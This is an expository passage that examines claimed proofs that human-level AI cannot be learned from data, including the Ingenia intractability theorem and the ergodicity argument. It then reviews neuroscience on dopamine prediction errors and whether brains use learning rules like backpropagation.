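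Suppose, for example, that each neuron outputs zero when its total is negative and the total itself otherwise. Five such neurons can approximate $x^2$ between 0 and 1 by joining six points on the curve with straight lines, with an error of at most 0.01. Ten neurons reduce the largest error to 0.0025. The theorem does not cover inputs outside the chosen range, and at $x = 2$ the five-neuron network outputs 2.8 instead of 4.

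Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, accept that the theorem shows networks have the capacity to represent the right function. They correctly point out that it doesn't establish whether training on a finite amount of data will ever find the weights, that it covers only a bounded range of inputs, and that it assumes there is a stable function to approximate. The theorem also puts no limit on how many neurons the network may need.

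Finding a function from examples is harder than representing it, because the examples don't determine the answers for unseen cases. Consider rules that give a yes-or-no answer for each combination of three yes-or-no inputs. There are eight combinations and therefore 256 possible rules. A learner who has seen the right answers for six combinations can eliminate all but four rules, but those four split evenly between yes and no on each of the other two combinations. Averaged over all 256 rules, every learner is right about unseen combinations exactly half the time. The *no-free-lunch theorems* generalise this result.

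A learner can do better only if some rules are more likely than others and it favours the likely ones. Its *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer some generalisations before it sees any data. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image, so what they learn about an edge in one corner carries over to the others. This bias suits photographs but would not suit a table of tax codes. Guerzhoy (2024) states in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that no model is necessarily best on an arbitrary problem, but that a good model exists for any particular computable function. So the no-free-lunch theorems show that learning human cognition requires a suitable bias, not that human cognition is unlearnable.

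### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They do not object to the idea that cognition is a form of computation, which they consider useful for building theories. But they say they "formally prove" that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is *intractable*. In complexity theory, this means roughly that the time any method needs grows faster than every fixed power of the problem's size. For example, a method that takes $2^n$ steps would need about 40,000 years for $n = 100$ on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second.

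Their proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under idealised conditions. If even she cannot succeed, they reason, real engineers have no chance. Her task is called AI-by-Learning. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations paired with the behaviour that people show in them, and she has to find a program, no longer than a given length $K$, such that

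$$P(\text{suitable behaviour}) - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

The first term is the program's chance of responding suitably to a situation $s$ drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, where $|B|$ is the number of possible behaviours and $|B_s|$ is the number that would be suitable in $s$. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be suitable, guessing works 1% of the time. Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, where $n$ is the size of the situation, and the margin may be as small as one divided by a fixed power of $n$. Her method may also fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast. These requirements are far weaker than any we would set for a machine with human cognition, so if even they couldn't be met, the result would seriously undermine the sufficiency claim.

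To show that the task is intractable, the proof connects it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets samples, each a string of $n$ bits with a one-bit answer, and must say which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one of them does. Either some efficient program below a certain size gives the right answer every time, or every program below that size is right only half the time, within a vanishingly small margin. Hirahara proved in 2022 that problems of this type are NP-hard. Nobody has found a fast general method for any NP-hard problem, and hardly anyone expects one.

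The proof then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give her method the samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, treating each string as a situation and each answer as a behaviour. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so guessing succeeds half the time.
3. If a short perfect program exists, her method will, after enough attempts, return a short program that is noticeably better than guessing. If none exists, it cannot return one, because every short program is about as good as a coin toss.
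4. Test the returned program on fresh samples. About 40,000 of them are enough to tell a success rate of 51% from one of 50%.
5. The result of the test solves the puzzle. Since no fast method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, Ingenia's method cannot exist.

Computer scientists call this kind of argument a *reduction*. It is a standard way to show that one problem is at least as hard as another.

### Guerzhoy's objection

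The problem is in step 2. In the main text, Ingenia's method learns from situations and human behaviour. The puzzle's samples are strings of bits that may have nothing to do with people, and a method that works on the first kind of data could fail completely on the second. Guerzhoy noticed that the appendix avoids this problem by requiring Ingenia's method to work "regardless of the distribution", as long as a computer can generate the samples in a reasonable time. The proof can work with that requirement, but it then concerns a machine that can learn practically any pattern from examples. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that no efficient learner can do that.

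Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to human behaviour, so one can replace human behaviour throughout with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that programs learn to classify. The same steps would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, although a convolutional network learned to do it well in 2012. A defender might answer that the problem really is intractable and engineers got lucky, so Guerzhoy adds a much simpler task: deciding whether an image is on average brighter or darker than mid-grey. The proof would imply that learning this is intractable too.

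Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly produce strings that other speakers recognise as sentences. The distributions that learning algorithms are known to fail on look very different. A typical example is a cryptographic hash function, where changing one letter of the input changes the output beyond recognition. Nobody has shown that people's responses to situations are like this.

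The underlying mistake is to treat *worst-case* hardness as if it applied to every case. Guerzhoy compares this to SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions. If SAT has no fast general method, as most experts believe, then every method is slow on some lists, but a particular list may still be easy. Suppose that each condition mentions only two variables, as in "A or B", "not A or B" and "not B or C". If A is true, the second condition forces B to be true and the third then forces C to be true, which satisfies the whole list. Because each choice forces the next, a computer can solve lists of this kind quickly even when they are very long. Anyone who claims that a given list is hard has to show that it has no such shortcut, and the Ingenia theorem doesn't show this for human behaviour.

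A learning system only needs a bias that happens to fit the data it receives. It doesn't have to handle data it will never receive, and nobody has to know the data's structure in advance. Early image classifiers, for example, worked before anyone had a complete theory of photographs. This answers a possible reply from van Rooij and colleagues, that engineers must prepare for anything because they have no mathematical description of human behaviour.

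Ingenia's idealised conditions don't make the argument work either. They were supposed to make her task easier than the real one, so that the real task would be at least as hard as hers. As Guerzhoy observes, they do make it easier in some respects, but requiring success on every distribution may make it much harder in another.

Someone might try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that can't be learned, such as following instructions for a cipher. Guerzhoy doubts that this is enough. People have limited working memory, so they would carry out a complicated procedure with pen and paper, and learning may become much easier if the training data include the intermediate steps. Learning can also be impossible just because the data leave out something essential. For example, no learner can predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key if it never sees the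 key, but neither could a human onlooker. A repaired proof would have to show that the unlearnable part matters to cognition.

I find no gap in this objection, though it is easy to read too much into it.

 

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, that human behaviour can be learned, and he allows that nobody may ever find the right inductive biases. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) surveys arguments that language models face some built-in limit, and similarly concludes that even those that can be stated formally are far from proofs. This is often because the relevant cognitive science is too undeveloped or because worst-case results are weak evidence about average cases.

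The claim is still being made, however. Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, warn psychologists about several traps in using AI for research. In Radboud University's announcement of the paper, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij cites their earlier research and repeats that no amount of training can bring AI systems to human-level cognition, or even close to it. Neither the paper's abstract nor the announcement mentions the objection about arbitrary distributions or offers a new proof. Guest also argues that prediction is not explanation. People made tide tables long before they knew what caused the tides. This is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind, but it concerns mechanism rather than performance. A machine that predicted human behaviour as well as tide tables predict the tides would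 be close to matching human performance.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue for a different reason that learning must fail, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) and again in 2026. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Landgrebe and Smith hold that no one can build an adequate model of a *complex system*, meaning one that keeps changing, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts. Human beings and their surroundings are both complex systems, so they conclude that no computer, however fast, will reproduce human intelligence.

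The formal part of the argument depends on *ergodicity*. A process $X(t)$ is ergodic, for the quantity being measured, if the average over a long stretch of one history equals the average over all possible histories at one moment:

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

In an idealised bottle of water at rest, following one molecule for long enough shows how all the molecules are spread out. In a non-ergodic process, the average over time for one member differs from the average across all members at one moment, or never settles on a value.

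They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler tosses a fair coin again and again, and each toss multiplies her wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05$$

so the mean wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 0.9, which comes to a factor of $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$ per round, a decline of about 5%. If everyone starts with 100 pounds, the mean after 100 rounds is about 13,000 pounds, while a gambler with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence. Only about 14% of players finish with more than they started with. The enormous fortunes of a few lucky ones pull up the mean.

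Training minimises a system's average error on past examples. Low error on those examples guarantees good performance later only if the new cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep producing situations that the old distribution did not contain. They conclude that nobody can sample human intelligence adequately.

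Their own example shows that non-ergodicity is not enough for this conclusion. The gambler's wealth is non-ergodic, yet a learner who watched a few hundred tosses would discover the two factors and their equal odds, and could then work out both the mean and the typical decline. Neither the learner nor a person could predict the next toss. A simpler example is a bag in which half the coins have two heads and the rest have two tails. Someone draws one coin and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because every history is all heads or all tails, while the average over histories is one half. Yet after a single toss, anyone can predict all the others.

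Landgrebe and Smith concede that the gamble is simpler than real complex systems, which they say lack its recurring patterns. Their whole argument depends on that claim, but the definition of ergodicity doesn't support it. Human behaviour changes, but grammar, gravity and the habits of relatives are stable enough for people to rely on them. When the distribution changes, a system loses the guarantee that it will do well, but it may still do well if what it learned also applies to the new cases.

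They also answer the argument from physics that ended in Deutsch's principle. They are strict materialists, but they argue that a computer could simulate a brain only if someone supplied the equations governing it and its exact starting state. That would mean describing roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles and the environment that the brain constantly exchanges energy with, and nobody can make the necessary measurements. They add that even a perfect simulation would follow only one possible history and would not predict an open environment.

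The reply about measurement is convincing against a plan to copy a person particle by particle. But learning is attractive because it doesn't need the equations. Programs learned to recognise faces without anyone first writing down the physics of a face or of the brain that recognises it. The point about a single history is no stronger than the objection from chaos, since a machine only has to cope as well as people do.

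### What would a brain have that a machine must lack?

Brains face the same difficulty as machines, since they have no information from the future either. A person's response to a new situation depends on what she senses at that moment and on the state of her brain, which past evolution and experience have shaped. If the past contains enough regularity for her to respond sensibly, a machine might be able to use that regularity too, and if it doesn't, she should fail as well.

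Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they say the brain has this ability. But they don't explain how the brain does it, and "without any preparation" is hard to accept when the brain has evolved over hundreds of millions of years. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, raised the same objection to their book. His *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) asks whether people are supposed to have some mysterious, vitalistic ability that machines cannot have. As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith have to say no. They would then need to name the physical process responsible and show that no machine could have an equivalent.

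They come closest to a proof when they appeal to practical intelligence, the unconscious know-how that guides most of what people do. They say that no relevant training data for it could ever exist. This identifies a possible difference between brains and machines. But a child gets her data from using her hands, and a robot with hands and sensors could collect data in the same way, even though nobody can write down everything a hand learns from tying shoelaces. If present robots collect too little data, that doesn't make the learning mathematically impossible.

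Rapaport mainly criticises the book's use of the word "cannot", which may mean that nobody currently knows how to model a complex system or that no method of modelling one could exist. The authors assert the second but support it with evidence for the first. They write of "existing" mathematics and "known" types of model, and they rely on the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out a future revolution in mathematics. Before Newton and Leibniz, equally distinguished people could have said that nobody would ever invent calculus. The authors compare their result to the impossibility of solving the halting problem, but they do not derive a contradiction, as Turing did to prove his result. The 2026 restatement also shifts between the two meanings, first calling artificial general intelligence mathematically impossible and later describing the necessary models as unobtainable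 in practice.

Brooks also suspected that the study of living systems lacked its equivalent of calculus, and he took this as a reason to look for new mathematics.

Rapaport also asks why a machine would need a perfect model. The book's standard for self-driving cars is the reliability of mathematical proof, which no human driver meets. People have to act on partial models of the world. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued in 1985 that a thinker who left nothing out would be overwhelmed by detail and unable to act. Human-level intelligence also covers a range of abilities, and a machine only has to get within that range.

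Landgrebe and Smith's argument against partial models is that an approximation of a complex system drifts away from reality exponentially. This is a serious problem for long-range forecasts. If an error of one millimetre doubles every second, it exceeds a kilometre after 20 seconds. But if a driver looks at the road again every second and starts afresh from what she sees, her error never exceeds two millimetres. Animals constantly correct themselves this way, and machines with sensors can too.

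### What a valid proof would have to specify

Neither argument rules out learning human cognition from data, and a better one would need several things that both lack. The most basic is a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, precise enough for a theorem to apply to it and narrow enough that the theorem wouldn't also rule out learning simple tasks such as sorting photographs by brightness. Guerzhoy considers the lack of such a definition a fundamental barrier, because nobody can write down the distribution of human responses to situations. The definition would also have to specify how well the machine must perform. Requiring perfection would make a proof easier but much less interesting, since people would also fail to meet that standard.

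The proof would then have to specify the learner and the data it receives. Showing that a learner with no useful bias fails would only repeat the no-free-lunch theorems. The proof would have to cover every bias that engineers might build in or an evolutionary search might find, or else explain why the right one is beyond their reach. The data matter because a machine that reads text faces a different problem from one that can move objects and ask questions. The proof would also have to apply at human scale. Complexity theory describes how the required computation grows as problems get larger without limit, but human brains and lifespans are limited, so a method that is hopeless for enormous problems might still be feasible for problems of human size.

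Children are the hardest case for any such proof, because they acquire adult cognition within about twenty years from what they inherit and a finite amount of experience. To prove that a machine with an equivalent starting point and equivalent experience could not do the same, someone would have to identify something that children have and the machine lacks.

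## Do brains use learning rules like those of artificial networks?

Children learn, so their brains must have some procedure for changing connections that works on the data a child gets. If engineers already use a similar procedure, brains don't learn by a method unknown to engineers. The best evidence for this similarity comes from research on reward, where an algorithm from computer science fitted the firing of single neurons very well, although researchers now disagree about whether it is the right one.

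### A light, a pause and some juice

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought temporal-difference learning into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. Data on how animals learn to predict events had inspired it. The learner keeps a running prediction, $V(t)$, of all the reward still to come, and at each moment it calculates

$$\delta(t) = r(t) + \gamma V(t+1) - V(t)$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward at that moment, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. $\delta$ is the *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward expected before. A positive error raises $V(t)$ and a negative one lowers it. The learner can judge a prediction before the final outcome is known, because it uses the next prediction in place of that outcome.

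Suppose a light comes on and, after a short pause, juice with a reward value of 1 arrives. Let $\gamma$ be 1. Every prediction starts at zero and changes by half its error after each trial. No earlier cue predicts the light, so the prediction before it stays at zero.

| Trial | Error at the light | Error as the pause begins | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
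| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial, only the juice causes a prediction error, which raises the prediction for the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, the pause therefore causes an error too, which raises the prediction for the light. Eventually the whole error occurs at the light, and juice that arrives on time causes none.

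Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this algorithm with recordings from neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger, into regions involved in motivation and choice. In one task, a monkey received a drop of juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a burst after the juice. Several days later, they fired the burst after the light instead. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell well below its resting rate at the moment when the juice would have come. That moment was more than a second after the light, and nothing in between marked the time, so the activity depended on some internal record of when juice was due.

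The algorithm also explains an effect called *blocking*. A rat learns that a light predicts food. If a sound then accompanies the light and the same food follows, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and so there is no error to learn from.

To get the timing right, Schultz and colleagues assumed that the light starts a chain of internal signals, one for each later time step, each with its own adjustable weight. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how brains represent a stimulus over time, and critics later focused mainly on this assumption. The formula also takes the reward as given, although inborn circuits determine much of what an animal finds rewarding.

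### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

In the standard account every dopamine neuron works with the same average prediction. Machine-learning researchers found that artificial agents do better if they learn the whole range of possible rewards, and one way to do this is to give each predictor different learning rates for good and bad surprises:

$$V_i \leftarrow V_i + \begin{cases}\alpha_i^{+}\,\delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i > 0\\ \alpha_i^{-}\,\delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i < 0\end{cases}$$

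If a reward is equally likely to be 2 or 10 drops, a predictor that learns equally fast from rewards above and below its prediction settles around the average of 6. One that learns three times as fast from rewards above its prediction settles around 8, and one that learns three times as fast from rewards below its prediction settles around 4. A reward of 7 drops would fall short of the prediction of 8 but exceed the other two. Together, the three predictions contain information about the spread of rewards that the average leaves out.

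Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this code in single dopamine neurons. On each trial, the animal received one of seven volumes of liquid at random. If all the neurons shared one prediction, they should all switch from a dip in firing to a burst at about the same volume. Instead, their switching points differed substantially, and some cells already switched between the two smallest rewards. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single neurons of a frontal region in primates, and finds that neurons differ in how fast they learn from good and bad surprises.

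Dopamine learning also seems to involve statistical inference. In *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018) trained mice in two situations, one with small rewards and one with large, and then occasionally gave them intermediate rewards. The dopamine response rose and fell as reward size increased, whereas it should have risen steadily if it depended only on the amount. This makes sense if the mouse first works out which situation it is probably in. A reward slightly above the small one would then be better than the mouse expected, and one slightly below the large one would be worse.

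### Looking backwards from the reward

DeepMind (2020), the AI company where several of Dabney's co-authors worked, called the reward-prediction-error account one of the most successful quantitative theories in neuroscience. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argued that the account is wrong even in the nucleus accumbens, the brain region where it had the strongest support.

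In their alternative, an animal that receives something important searches its memory for what came before. Suppose a bell rings ten times and a drop of juice follows each time, so the probability of juice given the bell is 1. If an experimenter adds ten drops of juice with no bell, that probability stays at 1, but the probability that a bell preceded a given drop falls to one half. The algorithm learns this backward probability, checks whether it is higher than chance, and converts it into a forward prediction using Bayes' rule. On this account, dopamine marks an event as one whose causes the animal should learn.

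The two accounts make the same predictions for most classic experiments, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the predictions differ and measured dopamine release in mice. Several of the tests clearly distinguished between the accounts.

| Test | If dopamine is a reward prediction error | If learning is retrospective | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained mice get sugar water at random times | Response to sugar shrinks slightly with experience | It grows | It grew in every mouse |
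| Some drops come after a longer gap | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger |
| The delay from cue to sugar goes from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the cue falls | Little change | No significant change |
| The sugar stops coming | Response to the cue disappears as the mice stop licking | It outlasts the licking | It outlasted the licking |
| The cue sounds again before the first sugar arrives | Dip below baseline | Smaller rise | Smaller rise |
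| Two cues precede sugar, and a laser suppresses dopamine from the second cue onwards | No learning | Slower learning | Every mouse learned |

The first result is particularly hard to reconcile with the standard theory, because no prediction error can be larger than the error for a completely unexpected reward. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they were not gradually learning to like sugar. Jeong and colleagues also looked for a burst that moves gradually backwards from reward to cue, like the errors of 0.5 in the middle column of the juice example. They didn't find one, though they acknowledge that their result differs from that of another recent study.

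These tests are strong evidence against the textbook version of temporal-difference learning, which uses a fixed chain of time steps. They are weaker evidence against the theory in general, because a version with different internal states might fit the same data. Jeong and colleagues concede this but object that the freedom to choose states makes the theory unfalsifiable. Their objection is fair, and it also weakens the support from the theory's earlier successes, since some of them may have depended on the same freedom.

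The retrospective account also needs an extra assumption about what the animal represents. Qian and colleagues trained animals to expect a reward after a cue and then added extra rewards. Extra rewards that came without warning weakened the original association more than extra rewards that followed a different cue. If the animal only counts how many rewards the original cue preceded, both kinds should weaken the association equally. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat cues for the same reward as alike, so that a reward after either cue still supports the association. This assumption is plausible.

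Both sides may find a newer result harder to accommodate. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that how much mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time since the last one. If rewards come ten times further apart, mice learn about ten times as much from each, so an hour of training produces the same learning either way. Standard models update once per trial, so they predict that mice would learn more in an hour with more trials. According to the paper, a retrospective model explains the result. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) also do not rely on counting pairings in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*. They predict behaviour from how much a cue reduces the animal's uncertainty about when the reward will arrive.

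### Dopamine without value

Both accounts so far concern rewards, but some dopamine signals don't follow reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to choose a left or right port depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high tones. They recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region beneath the cortex that helps select actions. Dopamine there rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and the rise did not depend on the size of the reward.

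Greenstreet and colleagues interpret this as an *action prediction error*, the difference between what the animal does and how strongly the situation predicted that action. In the simplest version, a mouse that already goes left after 80% of low sounds has an error of only 0.2 when it goes left again. As this predicts, the signal shrank with training and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Artificially triggering dopamine there during a choice made the mice more likely to repeat that choice when they heard the same sound. But the mice didn't come to prefer the place where they received the stimulation, which suggests they didn't find the stimulation rewarding.

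A system that only strengthens whatever it last did would learn poorly. In Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations, such a system kept choosing at random because it had only random choices to repeat. When they combined it with a system that learns from reward prediction errors, the reward system found the right choice and the repetition system turned it into a habit. Together they learned faster than the reward system alone. Mice without a working striatal tail learned more slowly and less well.

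Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, trained rats to learn that one neutral cue goes with another before any reward was involved. In the formula above, $r$ and $V$ are zero throughout this stage, so $\delta$ is zero too. But dopamine release still followed errors in predicting the neutral cues, and later it followed errors in predicting reward. One of the two recording sites was the nucleus accumbens, where Jeong and colleagues had rejected the reward-error account. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, had already suggested that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal.

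These findings make it unlikely that one equation describes all dopamine signals. They are consistent with different parts of the brain using different kinds of prediction error, although the retrospective account may still be right about some of these signals.

### Which connection caused the mistake?

Even a correct theory of dopamine would leave *credit assignment* largely unsolved. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) describes dopamine neurons as sending a global reward signal to the striatum and frontal cortex. A global signal can indicate that something went well, but not which neurons helped. Turing's remark that a pupil learns very little from rewards and punishments alone applies here. Neurons could vary their activity at random and keep whatever preceded success, but in a large network the effect of one neuron's variation is hard to detect among the others.

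Backpropagation gives each neuron its own correction. Take an input of 1 that feeds two middle neurons, A and B, through weights of 0.5 and 0.4. A excites the output neuron with a weight of 2, and B inhibits it with a weight of −1. The output is

$$y = 2(0.5) - 1(0.4) = 0.6$$

If the right answer is 1, the error is 0.4. To find the correction for each middle neuron, backpropagation multiplies the output error by the weight that connects that neuron to the output:

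$$e_A = 2 \times 0.4 = 0.8 \qquad e_B = -1 \times 0.4 = -0.4$$

(In general it also multiplies by the slope of the neuron's response, which is 1 here.) With a step size of 0.1, A's input weight rises to 0.58 and B's falls to 0.36. The simple error rule changes the weights into the output to 2.02 and −0.984. The new output is about 0.82, so one round more than halves the error.

Suppose instead that A and B both received the output error of 0.4. Both input weights would rise by 0.04, but B inhibits the output, so its change would cancel part of A's. Together, the two changes would raise the output by 0.04, compared with 0.20 when each neuron gets its own correction. The gap widens in deeper networks, where a neuron's influence on the output depends on many connections after it.

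### Why neurons seem unable to do this

The calculation for A used the number 2, the strength of the synapse from A to the output neuron. Synapses carry signals in one direction, so a correction would have to return along a different connection. That connection would need to have the same strength as the forward one and keep matching it as it changed. Nobody knows of a general mechanism in the cortex that keeps such pairs equal.

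Timing is another difficulty. An artificial network first computes its answer, stores the activity of every neuron, and then sends the errors backwards without changing what it stored. Neurons in a living brain are continuously active, and feedback alters their firing. Errors can also be negative, like B's −0.4, but firing rates cannot. Dopamine neurons can signal negative errors by firing below their resting rate, but that rate limits how large an error they can express.

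### Corrections that don't need a perfect copy

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn without equal return connections. In their method, called *feedback alignment*, errors travel back through random weights that never change. If B's return weight is +0.3 instead of −1, B at first gets a correction in the wrong direction. But that correction makes B more active when the output is too low, and the ordinary rule for the output then raises B's forward weight. Over many examples, the forward weights tend to roughly align with the random return weights, and the corrections become useful.

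Feedback alignment works on small problems but scales badly. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that it and related methods fell far behind backpropagation on the ImageNet photographs. However, the return weights can be learned instead of staying random. In 2019, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues found that two methods for learning them, without copying the forward weights, came close to backpropagation on the same task. So the need for exact copying is probably not a fundamental obstacle, although it remains unclear whether the cortex uses either method.

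*Predictive coding* changes more of the procedure. Each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and separate error neurons compute the difference. Activity throughout the network then settles towards a pattern that reduces all these differences at once, and each synapse changes using only the activity of the two neurons it connects. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that this can approximate backpropagation. The settling takes many steps for each example, which makes it slow on ordinary computers, and training has tended to get worse as networks get deeper. Francesco Innocenti and colleagues reported training networks of more than 100 layers in 2025, but on simple classification tasks, which are much easier than what large language models do.

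### Settling before learning

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that letting activity settle before changing the weights may be an advantage in itself. In their *prospective configuration*, a network first finds the activity it should have after learning, then changes its weights to make that activity permanent. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the new activity follows.

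A small example shows why the order might matter. A dog sees its lead and expects both a walk and a biscuit. In a simple network, the lead is an input of 1 to a middle neuron, which drives one output for the walk and another for the biscuit, and all three weights equal 1. One day the dog gets the walk but no biscuit. Backpropagation with a step size of 0.2 lowers both the biscuit weight and the shared weight from the lead to 0.8. The next time the dog sees the lead, its expectation of a biscuit is 0.64, but its expectation of a walk has also fallen to 0.8, even though the walk happened.

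If the middle neuron settles first, its activity $h$ minimises the sum of the squared mismatches:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(h - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - h)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - h)^2$$

The minimum is at $h = 2/3$. An activity of 2/3 underpredicts the walk, and this new mismatch raises the walk weight a little, which compensates for the fall in the shared weight. With the same step size, the expectation of a biscuit falls to 0.85 and that of a walk only to 0.97. The biscuit expectation changes less than under backpropagation, but each unit of that useful change does less than a third as much damage to the walk expectation.

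According to the review *Neuronal Actin Remodeling and Its Role in Higher Nervous Activity*, networks of this kind appear to learn faster and do better on many problems that animals face, such as learning in changing contexts. This would help a creature that learns from one event at a time. It is not known whether the advantage holds in very large networks trained on huge amounts of data.

### Looking for errors in dendrites

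Another proposal separates predictions and errors by place. The large pyramidal neurons of the cortex receive much of their sensory information near the cell body, while feedback from other areas tends to arrive at the far end of a long branch called the apical dendrite. If the error arrived at that far end, the neuron could keep responding to sensory input while it learned. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a model of this general kind, with neurons that have several compartments. The model learns continuously rather than in a separate phase. Changing the strength of the feedback moves it between something like backpropagation and a method in which feedback pushes activity towards a target.

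Until recently nobody had a good way to check such proposals in an animal, because experimenters didn't know which neurons should become more active for the animal to do better at a task. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this by designing the task themselves. In each of six mice they chose two groups of four or five neurons, mixed together in the same patch of cortex. A computer rotated a striped pattern on a screen according to the difference in activity between the groups, and the mouse got a reward when the pattern reached a target angle. More activity in one group helped the mouse and more in the other hindered it, like A and B in the small network.

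The team measured calcium signals near each neuron's cell body and far out on its dendrite, looking for times when the dendrite was more or less active than expected from the cell body's activity. In the helpful neurons, the dendritic signal was relatively strong while the error was falling and weak while it was rising. The harmful neurons showed the reverse, in all six mice. A broadcast signal would have affected both groups the same way. When the researchers activated inhibitory cells that suppress the dendrites, the difference disappeared and the mice did not learn properly.

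These neurons were connected to the screen through a computer, so the brain had no forward synapse whose strength it could copy. It must have learned from experience which neurons helped.

A version of the work appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. In MIT's announcement, Mark Harnett, who led the work, called it the first biological evidence of neuron-specific instructive signals in the cortex. He contrasted these signals with dopamine, which he considers an inefficient way to learn because "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal."

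The match with backpropagation is partial. The dendritic signals followed *changes* in the error, whereas standard backpropagation uses the error itself. The signals were also faint. A decoder using them to predict whether a trial was about to succeed was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Suppressing the dendrites also reduced the neurons' overall activity, which could interfere with learning in other ways. Francioni and colleagues leave open whether the signals change synapses or are part of the moment-to-moment computation. Since the chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, the experiment does not show that the brain can pass errors back through many layers.

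Later work supports parts of this picture. Gable, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks*, recorded from the outer dendrites of mice during a licking task. When one dendrite produced a large electrical event, the accompanying surge of input was highly specific to that dendrite, so the wiring seems precise enough to send separate signals to individual dendrites. *Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction* connects activity in dendrites to physical changes in the small spines where synapses sit. Nobody has yet traced a neuron-specific error signal to the synapses it changes and then to better performance.

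### Unknown in detail or unknown in kind?

The dopamine research is far from showing that the brain uses an unknown kind of learning rule, which would take recordings that contradict every type of rule anyone has written down. When the standard equation failed Jeong and colleagues' tests, they already had another one that fitted, and both run on ordinary computers. Researchers disagree about which quantity dopamine represents, where in the brain it does so, and how animals keep track of time.

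How the cortex learns is less certain, because the only direct evidence of individual error signals comes from a few dozen neurons that controlled a screen. Several known methods could account for those signals, and the obstacles that made backpropagation look biologically impossible now look more like engineering problems with partial solutions. Probably only the details of the rule are unknown, but the cortex may use a principle that none of the known methods capture. Most substitutes for backpropagation scale poorly, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously. If the brain learns well with a method that fails in large artificial networks, the description of that method is missing something.

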